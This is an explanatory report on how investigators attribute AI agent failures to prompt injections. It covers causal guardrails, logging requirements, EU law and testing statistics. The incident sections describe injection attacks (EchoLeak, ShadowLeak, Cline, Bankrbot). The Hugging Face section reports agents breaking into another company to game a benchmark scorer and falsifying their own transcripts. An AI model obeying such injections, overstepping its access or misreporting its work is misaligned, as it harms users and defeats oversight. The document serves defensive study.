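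### Why AttriGuard still prevented unauthorized outcomes

The researchers then ran whole tasks, with the agent choosing its own actions. They ran each of 14 ordinary tasks five times, with and without AttriGuard. When the outside text contradicted the user, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3 percent) without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 (2.9 percent) with it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were so few tasks, with an interval of 4 to 43 percentage points.

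These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the two experiments measured different things. In the matched cases, the researchers supplied the unauthorized call, and the repeated step produced an identical call 57.5 percent of the time. In the live runs, AttriGuard had an unauthorized call to check only if the agent proposed one. The injected text achieved its goal in only 24.3 percent of undefended runs at full strength, so a weakened copy probably would have done so less often. The repeated step would then rarely match the unauthorized call, and AttriGuard works best when the two don't match.

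In a live run, the agent also continues after a block. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals in the runs with contradicting text, and after 12 of those blocks the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine proposals that would have carried out the user's wishes, and the agent recovered from none of those blocks. The warning that accompanies a block may explain the difference, because it directs the agent back to its task when the proposal was wrong but casts doubt on the correct action when the proposal was right.

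AttriGuard's benefit to the user is less certain than its effect on the attacker. The outcome the user had authorized occurred in 38 of the 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 47 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. With AttriGuard, the count fell from 60 to 52 when the outside text agreed with the user, and from 41 to 35 when there was no added text. These losses of 9 to 11 percentage points are larger than the 3 percent that He and colleagues reported, but they too come from only 14 tasks.

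Both unauthorized outcomes under AttriGuard seem to have come from a software fault. After certain blocks, the version that Ahad and colleagues tested let the agent's next calls run unchecked. Of the 168 privileged calls in the defended runs, 18 went unchecked, and two of those had the unauthorized effect. A small patch restored the checks. If those two calls produced the two unauthorized outcomes, the causal test missed no unauthorized action in the live runs.

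### Influence and permission

Outside text may decide only what the user has left open. He et al. give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page can legitimately influence which of them gets the email, but it has no authority to make the agent email Carol. Its influence could be equally strong in both cases, so a guardrail must account for the limits of the request as well as the strength of the influence.

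When a user makes a broad request that leaves decisions to a document, a causal check can mistake a legitimate action for an attack, or the reverse. CausalArmor's score makes an action the user delegated look like an attack, because its details had to come from outside the request. AttriGuard can miss a real attack, because the request gives the agent reason to follow the document even after AttriGuard has rewritten it. The AttriGuard paper leaves out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, some because the user had left the decision entirely to the attacker's text and others because the attack needed no tool call. The paper acknowledges that causal attribution can't establish whether a text the user has chosen to rely on is genuine.

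An action can also break the rules without any outside influence. Suppose the support agent always reads 3/9 as 9 March when the customer means 3 September, and so treats an old purchase as recent. It would issue the same forbidden refund for the original ticket and the rewritten one, so AttriGuard would find an exact match and let it through. A program that compared the purchase date in the shop's database with the 30-day limit would stop both this refund and the one requested in the hidden sentence, without any information about what caused either.

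## What have investigations of real failures established?

The shop in the kettle example has the ticket, the agent and the order record, so it can replay the refund hundreds of times. Investigators of real incidents usually have less to work with. How firmly they can establish a cause depends mainly on which records survive and how likely the harmful action was without an injection.

### EchoLeak

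In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security built an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. They called it EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then tries to load the image, and that request carries the details to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

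The evidence that the email caused the leak is very strong. The researchers wrote the email, so they knew the exact text and could send it again. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Copilot retrieved data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe. An assistant would almost never do that by accident, so one success is enough to show that the email caused that leak, though measuring how often the attack works would take many attempts.

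The demonstration couldn't show whether anyone had used the attack on real victims. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Reddy and Gujral say only that there is no evidence of exploitation. Their wording seems better, because a victim would have had little to notice. The email told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The request also went through one of Microsoft's services, so Microsoft could probably find traces of an attack more easily than its customers could.

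ShadowLeak, a similar attack that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, leaves customers even less evidence to examine. A hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send inbox data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in any record on the user's computer or their company's network. As with EchoLeak, the known evidence is a demonstration, and no victims have been publicly reported.

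A distinctive output can also be good evidence outside a laboratory. Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University, hid a line of white text in an online exam question about the Industrial Revolution, instructing any AI system that read it to put something irrelevant about Madagascar in the essay. The Hungarian outlet Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026) reports that 32 of 35 answers included the Madagascar material. Essays on the Industrial Revolution rarely mention Madagascar, so the hidden line is by far the best explanation for most of the 32, although this wasn't a controlled experiment and a student could have copied the reference from a classmate. The kettle refund is harder to explain because an agent that handles refunds will sometimes issue a wrong one anyway.

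### Injections found in public

Finding an injection on a web page establishes only that someone put it there. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google searched an archive of two to three billion web pages per month and found that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It also reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found hidden instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. To learn whether any agent followed such instructions, an investigator would need records from the agents that read them, or evidence of a payment or leak that matches the instructions.

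### The unauthorized Cline release

An attack on Cline, an open-source coding tool, left more evidence. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent using Anthropic's Claude to answer new issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can post on GitHub. Each issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on.

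In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan found that a stranger could use an issue title to take over the agent, and from there reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. He tested the first part of the attack on his own copy of the project, and Claude carried out the injected instruction every time, though Khan doesn't report the number of attempts. He told Cline about the flaw on 1 January 2026 but got no answer until he published it on 9 February.

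On 17 February, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. It was available for about eight hours and installed another open-source program, OpenClaw, on users' machines. According to Cline's account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company compared the files with those of the previous release and found only two changes, the version number and the added installation command. The publisher had used a token that Cline had meant to cancel on 9 February, when it deleted the wrong one. Cline could therefore establish with some confidence what the intruder published and which token they used.

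The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's automated builds between 31 January and 3 February. One step had failed without output, which he recognized as a sign of an attack tool he had written and published. Someone had apparently tampered with the builds. Khan considered the agent that answered issues the most obvious way in, but wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. Rizwan explains what an attacker *could* do with an issue title. Neither presents a hostile title from a real attack or a trajectory in which Cline's agent obeyed one.

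*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside, AI-assisted investigation, reaches the firmer conclusion that the attacker found Khan's test attack before he published it, then used it on Cline's agent to steal the credentials. That would explain the timing. But its summary describes an attack on Cline's extension for the VS Code editor, and Cline says nobody compromised that extension, so the investigation's other conclusions also need checking against the original records.

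The intruder probably got in through an injection into Cline's agent, but the harm also depended on other failures. If Cline had answered Khan's report in early January, it could have removed the agent before the suspicious builds. If it had deleted the right token on 9 February, the intruder couldn't have used it eight days later. The injection and these mistakes can all be but-for causes of the release.

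### The Bankrbot transfer

In May 2026, a thief used one AI system's output to control another. According to *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, an article in the Russian outlet The Insider, the thief posted a Morse code message on X. Grok, xAI's chatbot, decoded it and published the result in a reply that tagged Bankrbot, an agent that can move cryptocurrency. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the owner of a wallet linked to Grok's account and sent 3 billion tokens, worth about $200,000, to an unauthorized wallet.

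The transfer is recorded on a public ledger, and it is very unlikely to have been an accident. An agent might choose the wrong recipient by mistake, but it would hardly send that many tokens to that stranger by chance just after receiving a command to do so. The exact wording of the original message is less certain. The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức's *Grok AI của Elon Musk bị hacker lừa tiền bằng mã Morse* reports that the message was gone soon after the theft, so outside analysts had to infer what it said.

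It is less clear which system failed. Grok decoded a message, which is an ordinary thing for a chatbot to do. Bankrbot then obeyed text from an account that its rules treated as the wallet's owner. The Insider reports that an earlier version of Bankr's software had blocked commands from Grok's replies, but the developers hadn't carried the block over to the new version. Bankr added a new block after the theft, and it could identify this useful repair without knowing the exact wording of the Morse message.

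### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the attack to the agents' efforts to pass a test, although it would have been natural to suspect that an attacker had hijacked them.

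OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a string of characters as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged information on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

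Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote before acting. Mainly from what the agents had written, they inferred that the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the string, and that they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. The Decoder had earlier reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR found that this was not the main purpose, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

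OpenAI's version of the test never made the check that the agents were trying to get around. An investigator who studied only the scoring software would therefore have found no reason for the agents to attack another company to learn about that check. In this case, the agents' written reasoning was essential evidence, though imperfect, because a model's reasoning may leave out things that influenced its actions.

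Some of the records were also unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples it found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out larger or better-hidden ones. There was also so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which Redwood Research estimates produced roughly 5 percent of the activity in the incident.

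More complete records changed the investigators' understanding. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned it was an agent's name.

The investigators also couldn't query the main model, so they couldn't rerun its decisions with tasks that could be completed or without the message board. Their evidence for the motive is strong, but it doesn't show how much each circumstance contributed. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

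Someone who read just one of these transcripts might have concluded that it recorded a prompt injection, because an agent found text containing an assignment, from a source its developer hadn't authorized, and went on to attack a company. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 whose work included assignments that could be traced to a single coordinating agent. Such an assignment arguably counts as an indirect prompt injection, but another of OpenAI's agents wrote it. Removing the assignment and replaying the decision could show that it influenced the agent, but not who wrote it.

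### Reports that reproduce one time in twenty

AI companies also receive reports of injections that work only some of the time. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting safety problems. It covers attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it cause harm or leak data, but the behaviour must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) instead asked for a single jailbreak prompt that worked on each of ten dangerous questions.

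An injection that works one time in twenty doesn't meet the 50 percent rule. OpenAI can also reward flaws outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and have a specific remedy, but it decides case by case, so a reporter might try that route but can't count on it. The reviewer may also never see the attack work. OpenAI's announcement gives no number of attempts, so the table is based on an assumed ten independent attempts.

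| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 attempts | Chance of at least 5 successes | Failures in a row needed to check a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | under 0.01% | 59 |
| 20% | 11% | 3% | 14 |
| 40% | 0.6% | 37% | 6 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 62% | 5 |
| 90% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 2 |

Ten attempts are too few to apply the rule accurately. An injection that works exactly half the time would have a 38 percent chance of failing the review, and one that works 40 percent of the time would have almost the same chance of passing.

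OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 50 percent, but the last column suggests one reason for a high threshold. It shows how many times in a row an attack must fail before a developer can be reasonably sure that a repair had some effect. If the flaw were unrepaired, a run that long would occur less than 5 percent of the time. An attack that works half the time must fail five times in a row, while one that works one time in twenty must fail 59 times. The developer may have to repeat the test after every attempted repair.

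A threshold also screens out coincidences. A reporter who tries many useless injections may see the agent make a rare mistake of its own and sincerely believe he has found an attack. Requiring him to reproduce the behaviour half the time almost eliminates this error.

The main objection is that an attacker can choose how often to try. If he sends an email with a 5 percent success rate to 10,000 employees who use the same assistant, he can expect 500 leaks. Someone who discovers such an attack also has a reason to refine it until it qualifies for payment, and the flaw remains unfixed in the meantime.

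An attack's success rate can fall far below the 50 percent threshold even when the evidence for its effect is strong. Suppose a reporter runs an agent 200 times with the injection and gets 10 leaks, then runs it 200 times without the injection and gets none. If the injection had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than once in 500 such experiments. A programme could accept this kind of comparison as an alternative to the threshold. It would still exclude most results that are due to chance, but 400 runs of an agent can be expensive, and the developer would still find it hard to test a repair.

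Severity ratings for a flaw can also differ even when the facts are clear. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both used the CVSS scoring system and agreed that the attack needed no special access and no action by the user. CVSS has no separate entry for the share of attempts that succeed. Its closest measure is attack complexity, which is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success.

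In Cline's case, the disagreement was about severity. Rizwan describes the effect on users as low, because the added program was harmless and available only briefly. *Agent Compromised by Agent* objects to the low rating and considers the severity as high as it gets. Rizwan was describing what the intruder did with the token, but the intruder could also have used it to publish malicious software to everyone who installed or updated Cline during those eight hours.

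## What records does an investigation need?

An ordinary activity log of the kettle refund might show that the agent opened a ticket at 10:02, looked up an order at 10:03 and paid a refund at 10:04. The shop could learn from it who got the money and when, but not why the agent paid, because the log would leave out the hidden sentence and the purchase date that the agent received. The shop would need both to replay the agent's run.

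### What to keep from the run

To reconstruct the run, the shop needs the whole trajectory, meaning the text the model received at each step, its outputs, and the tool calls and their results in order. To replay the run with one element changed, it also needs to know which model, software and settings produced the run. It needs the random draws as well to answer some questions. For each record, the table gives the question that the shop would struggle to answer without it.

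| Missing record | Question |
|---|---|
| Exact context at each step | Did the model receive the hidden sentence? |
| Source of each passage | Did the customer write it? |
| Order of the steps | Had the agent seen the purchase date when it decided? |
| Tool results and their times | Did the database give the right date at that moment? |
| Model and software version | Do the replays test the system that paid? |
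| Sampling settings | How often would that system pay without the sentence? |
| Random draws | Under a given coupling, would this run have ended in a refund without the sentence? |

The exact context is easy to lose by accident. Helpdesk software may save the ticket as the employee saw it, without the hidden sentence. If compaction shortened the correspondence before the agent decided, the original emails won't show what the model received. The safest thing to save is the text sent to the model, after all the other software has processed it.

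Software has to record a passage's source when it fetches the passage. If the ticket combined the customer's email with notes an employee had pasted in, the two would appear in the context as one block of text. Replays could show that the hidden sentence mattered, but not whether the customer or the employee wrote it.

A setting missing from the records can distort the base rate. For example, an investigator who didn't know that the software discarded unlikely tokens might replay the clean ticket and find refunds that the shop's system could never have issued.

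The shop could manage without the random draws in this case, because replays with fresh draws put the probability of necessity between 90 and 100 percent. If the shop can't save everything, it should prioritize the context over the draws.

### A proposal with four levels

Mahale included a specification for such records in his September 2026 paper. He wrote it for companies whose systems EU law classes as high-risk, but most of it would suit any agent. It has four levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

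- L0 is what he expects companies to file under the law, which is general documentation plus logs in whatever detail they choose.
- At L1, an investigator can recover the steps behind a decision and put them in order.
- At L2, he can also rerun a step with a different action while the rest of the run keeps its original randomness.
- At L3, the records support a finding about the cause that can withstand a hostile reading, including a statement of its uncertainty.

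Twelve requirements separate the levels.

| Level | Requirement | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | R1 | An identifier for the run, a number for each step, and the earlier step whose output it used |
| L1 | R2 | The type of each step, such as a model call, a tool call or a memory read |
| L1 | R3 | All inputs and outputs, or a hash of them with the content still retrievable |
| L1 | R4 | A fixed rule, with no model in it, for what the outcome was |
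| L2 | R5 | A key from which software can recompute the random draws |
| L2 | R6 | The probabilities the sampler drew from, or an adequate summary |
| L2 | R7 | Versions of the model and software, the hardware, and whether the server was batch-invariant |
| L2 | R8 | Whether each tool is safe to run again |
| L2 | R9 | What each tool read from outside, and when |
| L3 | R10 | The run itself, for as long as the company must keep its technical documentation |
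| L3 | R11 | Which company answers for the whole run, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds which part |
| L3 | R12 | The direction of each measured effect, and how often a calculated share was undefined |

R4 requires a rule because a judging model would add its own random mistakes to the result. For the kettle ticket, a suitable rule would be that the run ended badly if the software refunded an order more than 30 days old. R12 covers steps that influence the outcome in two opposite ways, so one influence can exceed 100 percent of the total.

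R5 requires more than a saved seed, because an ordinary random number generator produces its numbers in sequence. If the agent's note about the refund is 40 tokens long in the original run and 35 in the replay, the next decision uses the 41st number in the original and the 36th in the replay. Mahale wants software to compute the draws for each step only from the run's identifier, the step number and the repeat number. The note's length then doesn't affect the draws for the refund decision. He considers this the most important requirement to adopt early, because it takes no extra effort when a company designs its system and nobody can add it afterwards.

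Mahale believes that most monitoring software already reaches L1 and that the important step is reaching L2. Six of the requirements (R1, R2, R4, R7, R8 and R12) change what a company records but barely change the amount. R3 and R9 take more resources as the agent does more, and R6 takes the most. These are estimates, and no company has tried to meet the specification. Mahale claims that such records would make it possible to attribute an outcome to a cause, but does not claim that the attribution would be accurate.

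### What a log can't establish

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do. It calls the links between the parts of a run its provenance, and sorts them by how they got into the record. Software logs some links as they happen, for example that the refund tool received a certain order number. The agent reports others itself, as when it writes in its note that a recent purchase is the reason for the refund. A person or a model infers the rest later, including the link between the hidden sentence and the note. That link has to be inferred because the log can contain both the sentence and the note, but it can't show what the agent would have written without the sentence.

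According to the survey, the agent's own reports are the weakest evidence because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on one it never mentions. An investigator should therefore assess the three kinds of link separately. A single accuracy figure for all three would mix unverifiable judgments with facts that anyone can check against the log.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how good an agent's records are. The survey describes four possible measures, all of which it marks as only proposed:

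- Completeness is the share of what happened that the record contains. It is hard to measure because the missing part is, by definition, unrecorded. Researchers would need a test system that records everything, so that they could compare the two.
- Dependency coverage is the share of real causal links that the record captures. The survey suggests changing each possible cause and seeing whether the later step changes, at a cost of one replay per link. With an agent that varies from run to run, one replay would be too few.
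- Temporal consistency means that the record doesn't contradict itself, for instance by showing that the agent used a fact after something had cancelled it. This is the only one of the four that needs no outside answer key.
- Accuracy is whether the recorded links are the right ones. Competent people can disagree about this. One might trace the kettle refund to the hidden sentence and another to the visible complaint, so a score against one person's answer partly measures whether the two people agree.

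The survey also lists 25 benchmark entries and finds none that tests the whole chain from evidence to action. AgentDojo, for example, labels attacks and tool calls but not the evidence behind each decision. The researchers also compared descriptions of monitoring and provenance systems, and none mentions signatures or any other way to detect tampering. This matters in a dispute because the shop that holds the log may also be the party demanding its money back. Agents can also alter records, as METR found in the Hugging Face transcripts. Mahale's R3 wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it accepts a plain record in place of a hash.

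These findings have limits. Wang and colleagues built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, and they warn that a system's absence from it doesn't prove that none exists. They also rated the benchmarks themselves, without an independent second rater.

### Records that are out of reach

A shop that uses a hosted model can save what it sends and receives, but the full probabilities, random draws and server details usually stay with the operator. Mahale accepts that many companies will give up R6 in negotiations, and argues that the estimates would still be possible without it, though less precise.

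With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability, storing one token's distribution takes 200 kilobytes, and storing the distributions for a run of 5,000 tokens takes a gigabyte. To save space, an operator could store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, or recompute the distributions later from the saved context. Recomputing them requires the same model on the same kind of server. If the operator has withdrawn the model, an investigator can identify the version from R7 but can no longer test it.

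Several companies may also hold records of different parts of the same run. The shop has the ticket and the order record, the firm that built the agent may have the system prompt and the tool calls, and the model's operator has the rest. Without a shared identifier, comparing times could be the only way to match a refund to one request among millions on the operator's servers. R11 would fix this, but no company can meet it alone, because its partners have to record the same identifier.

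The context an investigator wants contains the customer's name, address and correspondence, and perhaps other customers' details if the agent searched old tickets. R10 would require organizations to keep all of it for ten years, which may conflict with privacy law's rule against storing personal data longer than needed. Mahale acknowledges that he hasn't analysed this possible conflict.

A hash, a short code computed from a text, can help a little. Any change to the text almost certainly changes the hash, so if the shop deleted the email but kept its hash, an investigator could later check whether the customer's copy was genuine. But the investigator couldn't recover the email from the hash, and a customer who had hidden an instruction in the email would have little reason to produce a copy.

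Some tools aren't safe to run twice. R8 sorts them into four classes:

| Class | Example in the shop | In a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Looking up an order | Safe to run |
| Idempotent (repeating it changes nothing further) | Marking a ticket as closed | Usually safe |
| Reversible | Adding a note to an account | Run, then undo |
| Unsafe | Paying a refund or sending an email | Refuse to run |

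The software must also record each time it refuses to run a tool. Suppose 40 of the 200 replays with the hidden sentence reach the refund tool, and the software discards those runs because the tool is unsafe. The other 160 contain no refunds, so the agent appears never to issue one.

The kettle refund is simple to handle because the harmful act is the call itself, so the replay can stop there and count it. A replay is harder to complete if the agent does something new, such as emailing the customer to ask for a photograph of the leak. Nobody knows what the customer would have replied, so the investigator has to invent a reply or leave the run unfinished.

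### Logging and investigation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes record-keeping duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The shop's support agent probably isn't high-risk, but a bank's agent that assesses loan applications would be, and it too could read a document with a hidden instruction. The table shows the main duties for such a system. The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organization that uses it.

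| Article | Duty | Falls on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Make the system able to log events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 73 | Investigate serious incidents | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Explain a decision to the person affected | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

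The first three duties would also have applied from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The logging duty lets providers decide much of what to record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and major modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the input that produced a match, only for remote biometric identification. A bank's logs could therefore show that its agent was rejecting too many applicants without showing which document led to a particular rejection.

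A technical standard might fill this gap. Mahale found that the Commission's request to the standards bodies only requires them to cover everything in Article 12, without adding any detail. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until 20 August 2026. It may contain the detail that the law lacks, but the draft wasn't public.

According to the text reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), the six-month minimum applies only to logs under the provider's control, and data protection law can require a different period. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. A general description of how the bank's agent works could therefore remain available for more than nine years after the record of any particular decision is deleted.

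Article 73 comes closest to requiring the kind of investigation this example needs. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule suits a random failure well, because a provider that immediately rewrote the system prompt could destroy the only version on which anyone could measure the failure rate. The provider could avoid this problem by testing changes on a copy.

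Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale points out that this right doesn't cover how the system produced its output. The bank could explain that the agent's score weighed heavily and that the applicant's income was too low, but it wouldn't have to find out whether a hidden sentence had lowered the score.

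Mahale argues that the postponement leaves a gap of about 16 months in which people can demand explanations and providers must investigate incidents, but nobody has to keep the logs. The right to an explanation may have little effect during that gap, however. It still starts in August 2026, a date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives, but the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

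Some systems may stay outside the rules for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private bank that launched its agent in 2027 and didn't change the design might never have to log anything under the Act, though replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change.

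The 2026 amendments let the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies it directly supervises to keep any data it needs to assess their compliance. Such an order can stop a company from deleting its logs, but it can't recover random draws that nobody saved.

### Presumed causation in product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) instead covers compensation for damage from defective products, which now explicitly include software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must have their own laws in place by 9 December 2026. Missing evidence can cost a company money under the directive, although it doesn't specify which records companies must keep.

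The shop couldn't use it to recover the refund. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use for work. Suppose a woman's AI assistant deletes her family photographs after she asks it to summarize an email. The email contained a hidden instruction to delete them, but the assistant also sometimes deletes files by mistake.

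She must normally prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The directive then eases her burden in several ways:

- If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect.
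- It also presumes one if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of the defect.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that she shows that what it presumes is likely.

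The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The causal link at issue is between the defect and the damage, so the hidden instruction matters less than it did for the shop. An assistant that obeys strangers' emails may be defective, and so may one that deletes photographs at random. If the court accepts that both are defects, she doesn't need to know which one caused the damage. The company also can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, because under the directive a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't lower it. The cause could matter later if the company that paid her tried to recover the money from the firm that supplied the model.

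The company also could not rebut the presumption just by replaying the email and showing that the assistant usually leaves the photographs alone. If the assistant deletes them on 2 percent of runs, it will leave them alone in about 98 of every 100 replays. A record of the actual run would be much better evidence, particularly if it showed that the assistant never called the deletion tool.

The main argument for the presumptions is that the company decides what its software records, and the user can't inspect the server or rerun the model. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* argues that presuming a defect when a company withholds evidence gives the company a powerful reason to cooperate. The directive requires a company to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so a company could try to protect itself by keeping no logs. But that would make the user's case harder to prove, which would strengthen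 her argument that the difficulty is excessive. It would also leave the company with little evidence to rebut the presumption.

The argument against them is that a company may pay for damage it didn't cause. Suppose 1,000 users of a defective assistant receive the email and 100 of them lose photographs. In a similar group with a sound assistant, 80 lose photographs because another firm's backup program is faulty. These rates match those for the weaker injection in the kettle example, so the defect was necessary for at least 20 of the losses and possibly for all 100.

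With a range this wide, the outcome may depend mainly on who has the burden of proof. If the users have to prove the causal link, each can show only a probability of at least 20 percent, and perhaps nobody will be compensated. If the court presumes the link, the company may have to compensate all 100, although up to 80 would have lost their photographs anyway. The company would struggle to rebut the presumption with these figures, because they are also compatible with the defect having been necessary for every loss.

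Better records would settle many of these cases, since a log of deletions would show whether the assistant or the backup program removed each user's files. The company is in the best position to keep that log, so it is fairer to resolve any doubt against the company. This argument is weaker for a small developer that builds on a hosted model and can't obtain the operator's records. It is weaker still when the doubt comes from the choice of coupling, because no record can resolve that.

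The last presumption will help more in some countries than in others. Having to show only that a causal link is likely is a real concession where courts normally demand near certainty, but it may change little where they already accept whatever is more probable than not.

A company could keep its logs for the AI Act's six-month minimum and still delete them long before the woman files her claim. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and the right to compensation generally lasts ten years from the product's release.

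## How can a system be relied on if its failures are random?

Good records help the shop find out why its agent paid a refund, but they don't show whether the agent is now safe to use. Suppose an injection causes a forbidden refund on 5 percent of runs. The developers reword the system prompt, run the same ticket 20 times and see no refund. If the new prompt had no effect, they would still get 20 clean runs 36 percent of the time, because $0.95^{20}$ is 0.36.

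### How many clean runs are enough?

To show with 95 percent confidence that an injection's success rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough clean runs $n$ to bring $(1-p)^n$, the chance of seeing no success, down to 5 percent:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last column of the table is for a tester who decides in advance to accept one failure.

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
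|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

"95 percent confidence" means that a system that fails at or above the stated rate would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. So 59 clean runs are good evidence that the new prompt had an effect, but the failure rate could still be 3 or 4 percent. Even a rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 10 forbidden refunds if attackers sent 10,000 such tickets.

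The same arithmetic applies to published results. With Claude Opus 5's safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one run, that result is compatible with an attack success rate of up to 2.3 percent.

Comparing two defences can take many runs too, because the attack success rate under each is uncertain. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) used 90 runs for most combinations of model and defence. It calculated that each group would need between 56 and 389 runs to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the differences it observed. It also warns that a defence that halves the success rate against Claude Haiku may do nothing for Llama 3.1 8B.

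### Independent runs, the same attack, an unchanged system

These calculations assume the runs are independent. Suppose the shop makes 300 runs by repeating ten tickets 30 times each, and one ticket in 20 contains wording that always works. There is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten tickets contains that wording, and in that case repeating them can't reveal it. Three hundred different tickets would almost certainly include several that contain it. But running each ticket once says little about any single ticket, so a tester needs to use many different tickets and repeat them.

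Government testers have found that a single run can give an incomplete picture of a model's performance. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes tests by AI safety institutes and similar bodies from nine jurisdictions. In one part, the testers gave two open models 79 hacking puzzles and ten attempts at each. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57 percent of the puzzles, and the other did so for 49 percent. These puzzles measure hacking skill, not resistance to prompt injection, but an agent's resistance could vary in the same way.

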